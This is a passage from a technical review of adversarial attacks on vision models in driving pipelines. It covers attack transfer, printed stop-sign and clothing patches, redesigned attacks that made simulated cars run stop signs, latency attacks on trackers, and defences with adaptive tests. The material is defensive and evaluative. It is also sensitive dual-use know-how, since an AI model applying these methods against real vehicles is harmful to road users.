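| Deformable DETR | YOLO versions | 74% to 75% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to differences between the detectors' heads and training objectives, but the YOLO models also have different backbones from Faster R-CNN, so the test does not separate these causes. A shared backbone also does not explain the strong transfer from Deformable DETR to the YOLO models, because only Deformable DETR uses ResNet-50. The patterns covered about 85% of the body and had no limit on pixel changes, so they may contain strong visible features that many networks respond to. A plain chessboard worked similarly against different keypoint detectors.

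Plain white, grey or random clothing had a success rate of about 6% against Faster R-CNN, so the weakest YOLO pattern, at 4%, was no better than ordinary clothing. However, another of the paper's tables gives a 79% success rate on Faster R-CNN for a pattern supposedly computed on YOLOv2, which contradicts the range of 4% to 30%. The 79% would make more sense for a pattern computed on Faster R-CNN, but this is inconsistent with the table's caption.

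An attack may also fail to transfer between models of the same family. Against an adversarial pattern computed on YOLOv2, YOLOv8 still detected 64% of pedestrians and YOLOv12 detected 92%.

#### When a transfer rate misleads

Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, tested four versions of DETR and one Faster R-CNN. They define the transfer rate as the points of average precision the target model loses divided by those the source model loses. On the COCO dataset, PGD perturbations generated on the ResNet-50 version of DETR had transfer rates of 106% to 109% on the other three versions and 55% on Faster R-CNN.

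The four versions differ only in the depth of their ResNet and the resolution of its last stage. High transfer among such similar models is weak evidence of transfer among detection transformers in general, so a tester should count the four as one family rather than treat transfer to the other three as three independent confirmations.

Dividing by the source model's drop in score can also make a weak attack look good. FGSM had a transfer rate of 67% on Faster R-CNN, and Nazeri and colleagues conclude that it transfers best between different types of network. But FGSM lowered the source's score by only 12.7 points, while PGD lowered it by 32.5. Faster R-CNN therefore lost about 8.5 points under FGSM and 17.8 under PGD, so FGSM did less than half as much damage despite its larger budget (about 13 levels, compared with 10 for PGD).

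Differences in clean scores can also distort the transfer rate. On KITTI driving images, FGSM attacks made on the ResNet-50 version of DETR had a transfer rate of 84% on Faster R-CNN, higher than on any other version of DETR. But Faster R-CNN had a clean score of 55.3, compared with 37.8 for the source model, so it had more points to lose. It lost about 33% of its clean score, while the source model lost 57%.

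### Methods that raise transfer

#### Moving the labels with the image

A perturbation often transfers poorly because the search exploits details of one source. Transformation-based attacks counter this by averaging gradients over randomly altered copies of the image, for example with blocks shuffled, rotated or resized. This works well for classifiers, since a shuffled picture of a dog still has the label "dog". In detection and segmentation, however, the labels have positions. Liang and Pun (2026), in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, therefore move the labels along with the pixels:

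$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_x L\left(f(T_k(x)),\, S_k(y)\right)$$

Here f is the source model, T_k is a random transformation, S_k is the part of T_k that moves pixels, and y is the set of boxes or the label map. Suppose an image is 640 pixels wide and a pedestrian's box runs from 100 to 160. Swapping the left and right halves of the image moves the pedestrian to between 420 and 480. If the label didn't move too, the attack would try to suppress a pedestrian where there isn't one. If a cut passes through a box, the method splits the box.

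The next table shows mAP on COCO for perturbations computed on YOLOv5 with 10 steps and a budget of 10 levels. I-C adds noise, shuffles blocks and resizes the image, while SIA combines several transformations.

| Attack | YOLOv5 (source) | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 33.7 | 51.9 |
| I-C, labels fixed | 19.8 | 24.8 | 36.8 |
| I-C, labels moved | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
| SIA, labels fixed | 1.6 | 10.7 | 19.3 |
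| SIA, labels moved | 0.03 | 1.3 | 5.7 |

The poor transfer from YOLO to Faster R-CNN in the clothing tests is therefore not evidence of a general barrier between these families. Liang and Pun change the whole image, however, so their attack can alter far more pixels than a clothing pattern can. Their results also show why the matrix should include a diagonal, which records how well each attack works on its own source model. With fixed labels, I-C left even its source at 19.8, so the attack itself was weak, not only its transfer.

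Moving the labels with the image also helped attacks transfer in segmentation. Perturbations computed with CosPGD on DeepLabV3 with a ResNet-50 backbone lowered another ResNet-50 network to 9.4 mIoU, but lowered the transformer SegFormer only from 71.9 to 54.9, which again fits the pattern that a shared backbone helps. DEM, which uses milder transformations, lowered the same two networks to 3.0 and 11.9 when the labels moved with the image. The comparison with CosPGD is unequal because DEM averages several gradients at every step while CosPGD computes one. This difference does not affect the comparison between fixed and moved labels.

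#### Shifting attention

Zeng and colleagues start from heat maps of the image regions that influence a classifier, a detector and a segmentation network. They average the three maps, rescale the result to between 0 and 1, and subtract it from 1 to get a map of the regions with little influence. A separate generator network then learns to produce perturbations that move a classifier's heat map towards these regions. Once trained, the generator can attack a new image without a further search.

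The combined map averages the values for the three tasks, although the researchers describe it as the union of the regions the tasks use. An average can underrate a region that matters to only one task. If the values at one position are 0.9, 0 and 0, the average is 0.3, and the attack may treat the region as fairly unimportant.

At 16 levels, the attack lowered Faster R-CNN to 16.5 mAP, compared with 18.9 for a combination of transfer methods designed for classifiers and 30.9 for dispersion reduction. At 10 levels, the attack was only slightly ahead of the combined methods, at 31.1 against 31.4. The attack used three source models, and its generator was trained on images from the same dataset as the detection test, so better attention maps may not explain its whole lead.

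#### Combining tasks

An attacker can also compute one perturbation on models for several tasks. Liu and colleagues found that the obvious method, adding the models' losses, worked better against the detector, DenseCLIP, than against CLIP. It lowered the detector's mAP to zero, but CLIP still ranked the correct caption first for 39.1% of images. They observed that the two models' gradients often pointed in different directions and that the detector's gradient dominated. For example, if the detector's gradient at a pixel is +5 and CLIP's is −1, the sum is +4, so the sign step follows the detector's gradient and goes against CLIP's.

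MT-AdvCLIP attacks the models one after the other. It first uses 6 levels of the budget on the detector, then up to 2 levels on making CLIP's output differ from its output on the clean image. This lowered the detector's mAP to 5.1 and the rate at which CLIP ranked a correct caption first to 0.24%. The attack trades some damage to the detector for an almost complete failure of CLIP.

MT-AdvCLIP ran 10 steps in each of its two stages, so it may have had twice as many steps as the other attacks. Liu and colleagues call the outcome transfer, although the method uses the weights of both models. The result shows that one perturbation can fool both models, but not that it would work on a third. Testing that would mean leaving at least one model out of the optimisation.

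### One model that follows several instructions

Some newer models perform different tasks depending on a written instruction. Florence-2, for example, can describe an image or locate the objects in it without a separate head for each task. An attacker who cannot predict the instruction needs a perturbation that works whatever the instruction is. Someone attacking the Segment Anything Model has a similar problem, because they may not know where the user will click.

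In *One Object, Multiple Lies*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) present CrossVLAD, a benchmark for cross-task attacks based on COCO images. An attack succeeds only if it makes the model misidentify one object in the same way on all four of the benchmark's tasks at once. Their attack, CRAFT, focuses on the object's region and aligns its tokens (the model's internal representation of it) with the intended wrong class. They report that it outperforms existing attacks on Florence-2 and other models.

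The joint success rate can be much lower than the success rate on each task. If an attack fools each of four tasks on 80% of images, it may fool all four on anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on how much its failures on different tasks fall on the same images. If its failures were independent across tasks, the joint rate would be 41%. A tester should report the separate rates too, because a pipeline that acts on one task's output can fail even when the attack does not fool every task.

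### Transfer to another pipeline

Two pipelines with identical weights may resize, crop or compress their frames differently. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations do not withstand resizing or flipping. Liang and Pun's perturbations survived mild processing. Under SIA with moved labels, JPEG compression at quality 90 raised average mAP only from 2.9 to 3.4, and reducing the images to 6 bits per colour had almost no effect. Neither test covers a complete camera pipeline.

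To find out why a perturbation fails on another pipeline, the tester can first change only the preprocessing, then only the model, and finally both. If the attack fails when only the preprocessing changes, that change is enough to explain the failure.

Measured transfer also depends on how the tester chooses the source model. In the driving matrix, perturbations from the ten other models left the Swin detector at 17.3 mAP on average, but those from the most damaging source left it at 11.5. Choosing the best source after seeing these scores assumes an attacker who can try perturbations on the target. For an attacker without that access, the tester should choose the source using results on other models, then test it once on the target.

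## From a fooled model to a failed system

A driving system combines detections from many frames and acts on them at particular moments. If an attack fools the detector in most frames but fails in the few that determine the car's actions, the car behaves normally. But an attack that rarely works can still cause harm if the system carries a single mistake over into later frames.

### Whether the car sees the sign in time to stop

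Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* whether printed patterns that hide stop signs would make a car drive through them. They tested this in four steps:

1. Print full-size signs, place them at the roadside and film them from 45 metres away to 4 metres.
2. Run a detector on the video and record how often it misses the sign in each of nine distance ranges.
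3. In a driving simulator, delete the sign's box at random at those rates, and pass the rest to a tracker, a planner and a brake controller.
4. Count the runs in which the car crosses the stop line.

The tests covered five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The detectors missed the sign in up to 71.2% of frames on average, but the car never crossed the line.

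A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 6 m/s², that is about 10 metres from 25 mph, 15 from 30 mph and 20 from 35 mph. If the tracker has registered the sign before the car comes that close, later misses make no difference. The table shows how often the detector YOLOv5 missed the sign with no adversarial pattern, with the published attack FTE and with the researchers' redesign of FTE.

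| Distance | Unaltered sign | FTE | Redesigned FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20–25 m | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25–30 m | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30–35 m | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Average of all nine ranges | 26.0% | 41.0% | 62.3% |

FTE worked mainly at distances where the car could still detect the sign later and stop in time. To make a pattern work at many distances, attackers average the loss over signs of different sizes in the image. Earlier attacks weighted every size equally. But a sign's size in pixels, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so for a car approaching at constant speed, the number of frames showing the sign at size s is proportional to 1/s². The redesigned attack uses these weights and covers only the distances from which the car can still stop. The average miss rate rose by 21 points, while the violation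 rate at 35 mph rose from zero to 100%. The violation rate was 80% at 30 mph and only 10% at 25 mph, even after a further change to the loss, because a slower car can start braking closer to the sign.

Average miss rates also include frames in which the detector would have missed an ordinary sign. The 71.2% comes from an attack called RP2 on the older detector YOLOv2. Averaged the same way, YOLOv2 missed the unaltered sign in 66.4% of frames, so the attack's pattern added only about 5 percentage points.

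The finding that existing attacks never succeed depends on the vehicle's settings. With a tracker that drops objects after five missed frames and gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², the original FTE pattern caused violations in 50% of runs at 35 mph. Braking then takes about 36 metres, so the car has to react at a distance where the detector often misses even an unaltered sign. Testers should therefore repeat every run with an unaltered sign.

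The simulation also deletes boxes independently in each frame, so at a miss rate of 50%, any given six frames have only a 1.6% chance of all being misses. In real video, misses probably come in runs, which would make it easier for an attack to get past the tracker's filtering.

Hiding pedestrians was easier. An existing pattern for T-shirts led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average, and the redesigned version in 82%. The results table doesn't include an ordinary shirt, so it is unclear how many of these collisions the patterns caused.

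### Thirty tests on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), a group with several of the same members, then tested commercially available cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They used four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They did not reveal which car gave which result, and they informed the manufacturers.

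The researchers reproduced RP2, FTE and a third attack, SIB, because none had public code. Each attack had already fooled models other than the one it was computed on. The researchers computed the patterns on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, without access to the cars' software, and applied them to stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, which gave five sign-recognition functions to test. With three attacks and two source models, there were 30 combinations, and the researchers drove past the sign three times for each.

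An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. This meant before the car passed a stop sign, but at the moment it passed a speed limit sign, because the cars displayed a new limit only then.

Only two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer to other models. The two were RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5. Both worked in all three runs against the stop sign function of the same car. FTE failed every time, although it had the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, and had fooled one unnamed production car in its original evaluation.

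An attack that fails in all three runs could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues argue that the lack of variation makes more runs unlikely to change the findings, but they concede that a much larger number might.

They also estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate counts all sales of five brands, but they tested one model from each of four brands, so "at least" is hard to justify.

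The low test speed may have made the attacks look weaker. The tests took place in a parking structure that allowed only 5 mph, and at that speed a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign. At 30 mph it takes less than 4 seconds, so the cars had about six times as long to recognise each sign as they would have on a road at that speed.

### Signs that stay in memory

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues parked each car in front of an ordinary sign, showed the sign for one or three seconds and hid it. They then waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the spot. In every run, three of the four cars kept the sign in memory and cleared it only after passing its position. The researchers call this spatial memorisation. An object tracker would typically have dropped the sign within three seconds.

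Memory of this kind has opposite effects on two kinds of attack. To hide a sign, the attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. To make a false sign appear, it has to succeed only once. If the moments are independent, the chances of success over a whole approach are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - a_j)$$

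where m is the number of moments, and h and a are the success rates of hiding and appearing at each one. Suppose there are 20 moments. An attack that hides the sign with 90% success at each moment succeeds overall with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or 12%. An attack that creates a false sign with only 10% success at each moment succeeds overall with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

Independence is a strong assumption. If a single condition, such as the angle of the sun, decided the outcome of a whole approach, hiding would succeed 90% of the time and appearing only 10%. Real approaches probably fall between full independence and this case.

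The number of moments is also uncertain. Over 30 metres at 30 mph, there are about two moments if the car needs a full second to store a sign, and 45 if it needs a twentieth of a second. The hiding attack in the example has an overall success rate of 79% in the first case and 1% in the second. The researchers average over this range and over three speeds.

The researchers applied the calculation to filmed signs and academic detectors. For attackers with full access to the model, FTE's success rate fell from 47.5% per frame to 5.2% per approach, largely because it hid the sign in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. SIB's fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. SIB's false-sign attack had a much lower per-frame success rate than its hiding attack, but reached 87.6% per approach. When transferred to other models, the false-sign attack reached 64.2% and the hiding attack 12.4%. The false-sign figures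 come from the formula, since the researchers tried only hiding attacks on the cars.

Memory of signs does not fully explain why the cars resisted the attacks. The one car that kept no memory of signs withstood all six attacks on it, and the only car fooled had such a memory. The attacks' poor transfer to the cars' unknown models is probably at least as important.

### Distance, angle, light and print

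Unlike a digital attack, a physical attack has to work under changing conditions, such as the camera's distance from a sign. From far away, the pattern covers only a few pixels and loses its fine detail. Close up, the sign is large and clear, and a pattern meant for a small image may stop working.

The viewing angle changes along with distance. From the lane, a sign 4 metres to the side is about 6 degrees off the direction of travel at 40 metres and 39 degrees at 5 metres. In earlier studies, researchers often drove straight at a sign and rotated it, which does not reproduce this combined change in distance and angle.

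Light affects both the pattern's colours and the camera's exposure. The tests on production cars took place on sunny afternoons at 25,000 to 30,000 lux, so they provide no evidence about results at dusk, in rain or under headlights. Holding the light constant also limited the number of runs, because 30 runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours for each car.

Printing also loses some of the pattern, since inks cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. The camera's processing then alters what remains. Neither of the two sign studies measured these losses separately. A tester can separate them by scoring the digital pattern at its intended size, then a photograph of the print taken straight on in even light, and finally photographs from other distances, angles and lighting conditions.

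### Do delay attacks make the system late?

The same gap between component and system affects attacks that flood NMS with false boxes. In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks, including Daedalus and Phantom Sponges, with a framework they developed called EVADE. They concluded that such attacks are "just fantasy" in their current form.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), reports tests of latency attacks across 15 YOLO models, seven hardware platforms, three export formats and three datasets. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or even between sizes of the same version. The universal patterns also failed on a new dataset, even when both datasets showed road scenes. The attacks did survive a change of export format, and one survived the conversion of the model's weights to 8-bit numbers.

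The conclusion about hardware is less direct, because Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS with artificial boxes rather than timing every attack on every device. They calculated how many boxes an attack would need to exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds. When NMS ran on a graphics processor, no attack could reach that number, because the detector caps the boxes it passes on. On an ordinary processor, the possible delay depends on the cap. YOLOv5 allows 25,000 boxes, enough for a delay of 2 seconds, while YOLOv8 allows 8,000, which keeps the delay under half a second.

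They also lowered the number of boxes the detector may report from 300 to 10, which cut the output under attack to between 6 and 8 boxes. Gu and colleagues point out that the software applies this limit only after NMS has finished, so the smaller output does not show that NMS ran any faster.

Results on small computers are less reassuring. The defence in *Can't Slow Me Down* (2025) raised an attacked detector's speed on an embedded Jetson board from 13 to 43 frames per second, so the attack had taken away most of its speed. EVADE also covers only YOLO models, not the tracker.

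#### From a slow stage to a crash

An attack that greatly slows one stage may slow the whole pipeline only a little. If a stage normally takes a share p of the total time and an attack slows it by a factor k, the pipeline slows by a factor of 1 + p(k − 1). For example, if a stage normally takes 5 of the pipeline's 100 milliseconds and an attack makes it take ten times as long, the pipeline takes 45 milliseconds longer. Whether this matters depends on how much time the system has to spare and what it does when a result is late.

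SlowTrack, an attack that floods the tracker, slowed tracking 454-fold and the whole camera pipeline 28-fold in its original evaluation. It caused about 95% of attacked vehicles to crash in a simulator running the Baidu Apollo driving software, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks. SlowPerception, which projects a pattern into the scene, caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds and collisions in 97% of simulated runs.

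The crashes may be due to poor tracking as well as delay. In a separate measurement on an embedded computer, SlowTrack increased tracking time from 3 to 140 milliseconds and reduced the tracking score MOTA from 57 to 1. A car that can't track the objects around it could crash even without the delay. To separate the causes, a tester can run the simulation once with the attacked tracks delivered on time and once with the correct tracks delivered late.

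Like Phantom Sponges, Groundswell attacks NMS and trades delay against keeping the real objects detected. It raised processing time from 15 to 41 milliseconds, but the detector found only 18% of the original objects. In a stealthier setting, the detector found 64% and took 24 milliseconds, within the 30-millisecond limit set by Groundswell's developers. They propose placing the pattern on the camera lens or projecting it, but tested it only digitally.

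### Recorded frames, simulators and real cars

*AD²* (2026) distinguishes open-loop tests, which replay recorded drives regardless of what the driving software does, from closed-loop tests, in which the software's decisions change what happens next. For example, if a car brakes late in a closed-loop test, the next frame shows the obstacle closer.

| Kind of test | Results of this kind | What it can show | What it leaves open |
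|---|---|---|---|
| Still images and recorded video | Per-frame miss rates, EVADE's transfer tests, Groundswell | Whether the model fails, and under which settings | How the vehicle responds |
| Timing on the intended computer | SlowTrack's 43-fold delay in tracking | Whether a stage is late on that device | Whether the delay causes harm |
| Closed-loop simulation | Stop sign violations, collisions under SlowTrack and SlowPerception | Whether an error reaches the brakes | Whether real images and real driving software behave the same way |
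| Production cars | 30 combinations on four cars | Whether an attack disables a function on sale | Why it fails or succeeds, and how other cars behave |

The stop sign simulations are partly based on physical tests, because their miss rates were measured with printed signs on a real road. The four production cars displayed signs to the driver, so a successful attack on them caused a missing warning rather than a failure to brake.

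Later work makes it easier to test the same attack in several ways. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) puts patterned T-shirts on simulated pedestrians and checks first whether the detector fails, then whether the car comes to a complete stop. *MetAdv* (2025) connects a simulator to vehicle hardware and physical vehicles, and includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks. With such a platform, a tester can use simulation to find the speeds and distances at which an attack changes the car's behaviour, then use the few available runs on a real vehicle to test those settings.

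## Choosing and testing a defence for a given architecture

A planner may need a correct output, a warning that the output is wrong, or an answer on time. Most defences provide only one of these. A defence that flags 99% of attacked frames still leaves the planner without usable detections in those frames. A defence that keeps the tracker fast may do so by discarding detections of pedestrians.

### Attacking the defence along with the model

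A test can badly overstate robustness unless it includes an adaptive attack, meaning one that takes the defence into account. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the network. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary PGD has no direction to follow, and the network looks robust. An adaptive attacker keeps the rounding when running the network but ignores it when computing the gradient. With a budget of 8 levels, this attacker can move a pixel from 100 to 108. The defence rounds these values to 96 and 112, so the network's input changes by 16 levels, twice the budget.

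Published defences that remove noise from the image before segmentation may have the same weakness. Croce and colleagues point out that researchers tested these defences only against attacks with limited computation, and that similar defences for classifiers failed under stronger tests.

### Image scaling

Quiring and colleagues proposed two ways to prevent image-scaling attacks. One is to shrink images with a routine that gives weight to every pixel, such as area scaling. The other is to keep the existing routine but use neighbouring pixels to rebuild the ones it samples. Kim and colleagues object that a new routine may not be compatible with existing software, that traces of the hidden picture can survive it, and that rebuilding pixels can lower the quality of clean images. The attack rewritten for area scaling was an adaptive test of the first defence. It controlled the label but left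 the hidden picture visible.

Decamouflage, the detector by Kim and colleagues, leaves the image unchanged and applies three checks:

- Shrink the image, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original.
- Replace each pixel with the darkest one in a small window, which tends to expose the hidden picture, and compare again.
- Count the bright points near the centre of the image's frequency spectrum. A clean image usually has one, while the regularly spaced pixels of an attack add more.

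Suppose an attacker alters a row of eight pixels, all with the value 100, by setting the first to 200 and the fifth to 0. Shrinking the row fourfold with nearest-neighbour scaling leaves (200, 0), and enlarging it again gives four pixels of 200 followed by four of 0. Six of the eight pixels now differ from the attacked row by 100 levels, a mean squared error of 7,500. The unaltered row would return unchanged. Kim and colleagues set the threshold for this check at about 1,715.

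The thresholds were chosen on one image collection and tested on another, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images. The first check alone classified 99.9% of the images correctly, as did a majority vote of all three checks. With thresholds set from clean images only, the vote was still correct for 99.8%.

Kim and colleagues use "white-box" to mean that the defender knows the attack, so a high score in that setting doesn't measure how well the defence works against an attacker who knows it. Such an attacker could hide a picture that differs only slightly from the visible one. If the hidden picture is the normal shrunken image plus an adversarial perturbation of 8 levels, the error in the example above is only 48. Clean photographs had an average error of 219, so the first check would probably miss the attack.

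The checks take up to 174 milliseconds per image on a desktop computer, which is acceptable for screening a training set but far too slow for video at 30 frames per second. Kim and colleagues report a 1% false alarm rate for the first check with thresholds from clean images, which would mean about 18 false alarms per minute at that frame rate.

### Segmentation networks with a robust backbone

Adversarial training attacks each batch of training images using the network's current weights, then trains the network to give the correct output for the attacked images. With k attack steps per image, training takes about k + 1 times as much computation as usual. Croce and colleagues reduce this computation by starting from a backbone already trained as an attack-resistant ImageNet classifier. They add a new segmentation head and train the whole network adversarially with a budget of 4 levels.

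The table gives mIoU on PascalVOC for a UPerNet segmentation network with a small ConvNeXt backbone. An epoch is one pass through the training images. Training compute is the number of epochs multiplied by k + 1, and excludes training the original classifier.

| Starting backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost | No attack | 4 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
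| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 |

With two attack steps and 50 epochs of training, the network became robust only if it started from a robust backbone; with an ordinary backbone, it had no robustness. An ordinary backbone reached the same robustness after six times as much training. Starting from a robust backbone therefore saves training, but only if a robust classifier is available to download for the chosen architecture.

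The clean accuracy lost to adversarial training depends on the data and the architecture. On PascalVOC, the network trained with five attack steps scored 2 points below the 77.2 of a network with ordinary training. On ADE20K, a harder dataset, the robust network scored 31.7 without an attack and only 4.9 under attack at 8 levels. A version trained with two attack steps scored 36.4 without an attack but had no real robustness. The older PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone scored 68.9 on clean PascalVOC images and 11.2 under attack at 8 levels, where the ConvNeXt network scored 34.6. The two networks differ in both backbone and head, so the comparison does not show which part is responsible.

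Croce and colleagues also tried training with the losses from their attack ensemble, SEA, but found no improvement over plain cross-entropy. A loss that ignores badly misclassified pixels helps an attacker because there is nothing more to gain from them, but a network in training has to correct those pixels.

All the robust scores come from SEA, which uses the defended network's own gradients. This already makes it an adaptive attack on adversarial training, which adds no separate component to bypass. The DDC-AT networks' scores fell to zero under SEA.

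### Object detectors

The available results make adversarial training harder to recommend for detectors. Chen and colleagues tested RobustDet, which changes the architecture as well as the training. A small network estimates whether an image is clean or attacked, and the detector mixes several sets of convolution weights according to this estimate. Another component is meant to reconstruct clean features.

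Chen and colleagues built RobustDet into a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD at 16 levels. The table shows mAP on driving images.

| Detector | No attack, all objects | No attack, small objects | Attack, all objects | Attack, small objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.2 | 12.4 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| With RobustDet | 19.8 | 8.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |

The defence reduced clean accuracy by a third and preserved about a fifth of it under attack. These figures may underrate RobustDet, which was designed for another detector and dataset. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that better training settings could improve both scores. A budget of 16 levels is also four times the one used to train the segmentation networks.

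PGD on the defended detector covers part of an adaptive test. A fuller test would add a loss term to make the small network classify attacked images as clean, so that the detector uses the wrong weights. Chen and colleagues do not describe such a term.

Detectors also usually start from an ImageNet backbone, so a robust backbone is a sensible starting point for adversarial training. Hardening the backbone alone is unlikely to be enough. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested an encoder hardened on its own with DeACL, and tailored attacks still succeeded. Croce and colleagues instead trained the backbone and head together. A tester can measure the backbone's contribution to a detector's robustness by running the same adversarial training twice, from an ordinary backbone and from a robust one.

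### Guarantees against patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change its output. For adversarial patches, the proof can rest on covering the patch. PatchCleanser, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), applies this idea to classifiers:

1. Choose a set of masks such that a patch of the assumed size always fits completely under at least one of them.
2. Classify the image once under each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
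3. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority label and add every other mask in turn. If the label never changes, return it.
4. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

Suppose an image of a stop sign is ten columns wide and a patch can cover at most two neighbouring columns. Any such patch lies completely under at least one of three masks, which cover columns 1–4, 4–7 and 7–10. Suppose also that the classifier still recognises the clean image as a stop sign when any one or two of the masks are applied.

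An attacker places a patch on columns 5 and 6 that makes the classifier return "speed limit". The first and third masks leave the patch visible, so the classifier still returns "speed limit", but the middle mask covers it and the classifier returns "stop". "Stop" is the minority label, so the defence adds the other masks to the middle one. The patch stays covered, so the label remains "stop" and the defence returns it.

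If the patch instead fools the classifier only under the first mask, "speed limit" is the minority label. Adding the middle mask covers the patch and changes the label to "stop", so the defence rejects "speed limit" and returns the majority label. The patch's contents don't matter in either case, because masking the patch gives the same image as applying that mask to the clean image.

The guarantee applies only to images that the classifier recognises under every pair of masks, which excludes many images of small or partly hidden objects. It also does not hold if the patch is larger than assumed, there are several patches, or the perturbation covers the whole image. Within these limits, testers do not need to search for an adaptive attack, because the proof covers all such attacks.

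Masking also adds computation. With 36 masks, checking the guarantee for one image takes 666 classifications, 36 with single masks and 630 with pairs. In normal use, the 36 single masks are enough when their labels agree. At 25 milliseconds each, even these would take 0.9 seconds unless the hardware processed them in parallel.

ObjectSeeker adapts masking to object detectors, which an attacker may want to stop from detecting an object. It draws horizontal and vertical lines across the image, blanks out one side of each line, and runs the detector on every version. It then adds any objects detected in these versions but missing from the original output. If a pedestrian stands in columns 60–80 and the patch is in columns 30–40, blanking out everything left of column 50 removes the patch and leaves the pedestrian. A patch on the pedestrian is harder to handle, because any mask that covers it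 also covers part of the person. The guarantee covers hidden objects but not false boxes, which a tester has to count separately.

### Adding hand-crafted features to a classifier

A defence can give the network a second description of the image instead of repairing the image. *SIFT-Graph* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extracts SIFT keypoints and connects each one to its five nearest neighbours. Each keypoint has a 128-number descriptor, two coordinates, a direction, a strength and a size, making 133 numbers in total. A graph network combines the keypoints into a 128-number summary. The classifier joins this summary to another 128 numbers from a vision transformer or ResNet-50 and uses both to choose a label.

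He and colleagues tested the method with PGD on three small-image datasets and report better robustness with only a slight loss of clean accuracy. They base the method on the claim that small perturbations change SIFT descriptors far less than they change pixels. But the two changes are measured in different units, and the comparison assumes that each keypoint stays close to its original position. An attacker can aim to break that assumption, since a small change near the detection threshold can remove or create a keypoint and so change the graph's connections. Their illustration of stable keypoints uses random Gaussian noise, which is not designed to exploit this weakness.

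An adaptive test must attack the network's pixel features and the keypoint graph together. Choosing keypoints and neighbours has no useful gradient, so PGD may change only the network's features and leave the graph largely unchanged. The smooth version of keypoint selection that Riba and colleagues used to attack SIFT matching could help PGD change the graph too. SIFT-Graph produces a single label, so it would need redesigning to protect a detector or segmentation network.

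### Comparing a detector with a segmentation network

Many pipelines already run two networks that should report the same objects. Chen and colleagues use disagreement between them as a sign of attack. They match each detector box to an object from an instance segmentation network if the two overlap with an IoU of at least 0.5 and have the same class. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the share of matched boxes and the share of matched segmentation objects, which simplifies to

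$$C = \frac{2M}{N_{det} + N_{seg}}$$

where M is the number of matches and N_det and N_seg are the numbers of objects reported by the two networks. If C falls below a threshold, the defence labels the image as attacked.

The tests covered all 30 pairs of six detectors and five segmentation networks at 16 levels. Performance was measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores lower than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC was above 85% for every pair, above 95% for most, and 99.9% for the best pairs.

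#### Why uneven transfer helps

The best pairs had similar architectures and backbones, which is surprising because the Qualcomm transfer matrix shows that attacks transfer most easily between such models. But the two networks in a pair fail in different ways. An attack on Faster R-CNN, for example, causes many more false detections of riders and motorcycles in that network than in Mask R-CNN. The table illustrates the effect on the score with invented numbers.

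| Situation | Detector boxes | Segmentation objects | Matches | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Attack affects only the detector | 28 | 10 | 8 | 0.42 |
| Attack affects both, unevenly | 42 | 23 | 1 | 0.03 |
| One pedestrian disappears from the detector's output | 9 | 10 | 8 | 0.84 |
| The same pedestrian disappears from both outputs | 9 | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |

Similar networks also agree more on clean images, which widens the gap between clean and attacked scores. Mask2Former paired poorly with Faster R-CNN, partly because it detected many nonexistent objects even without an attack.

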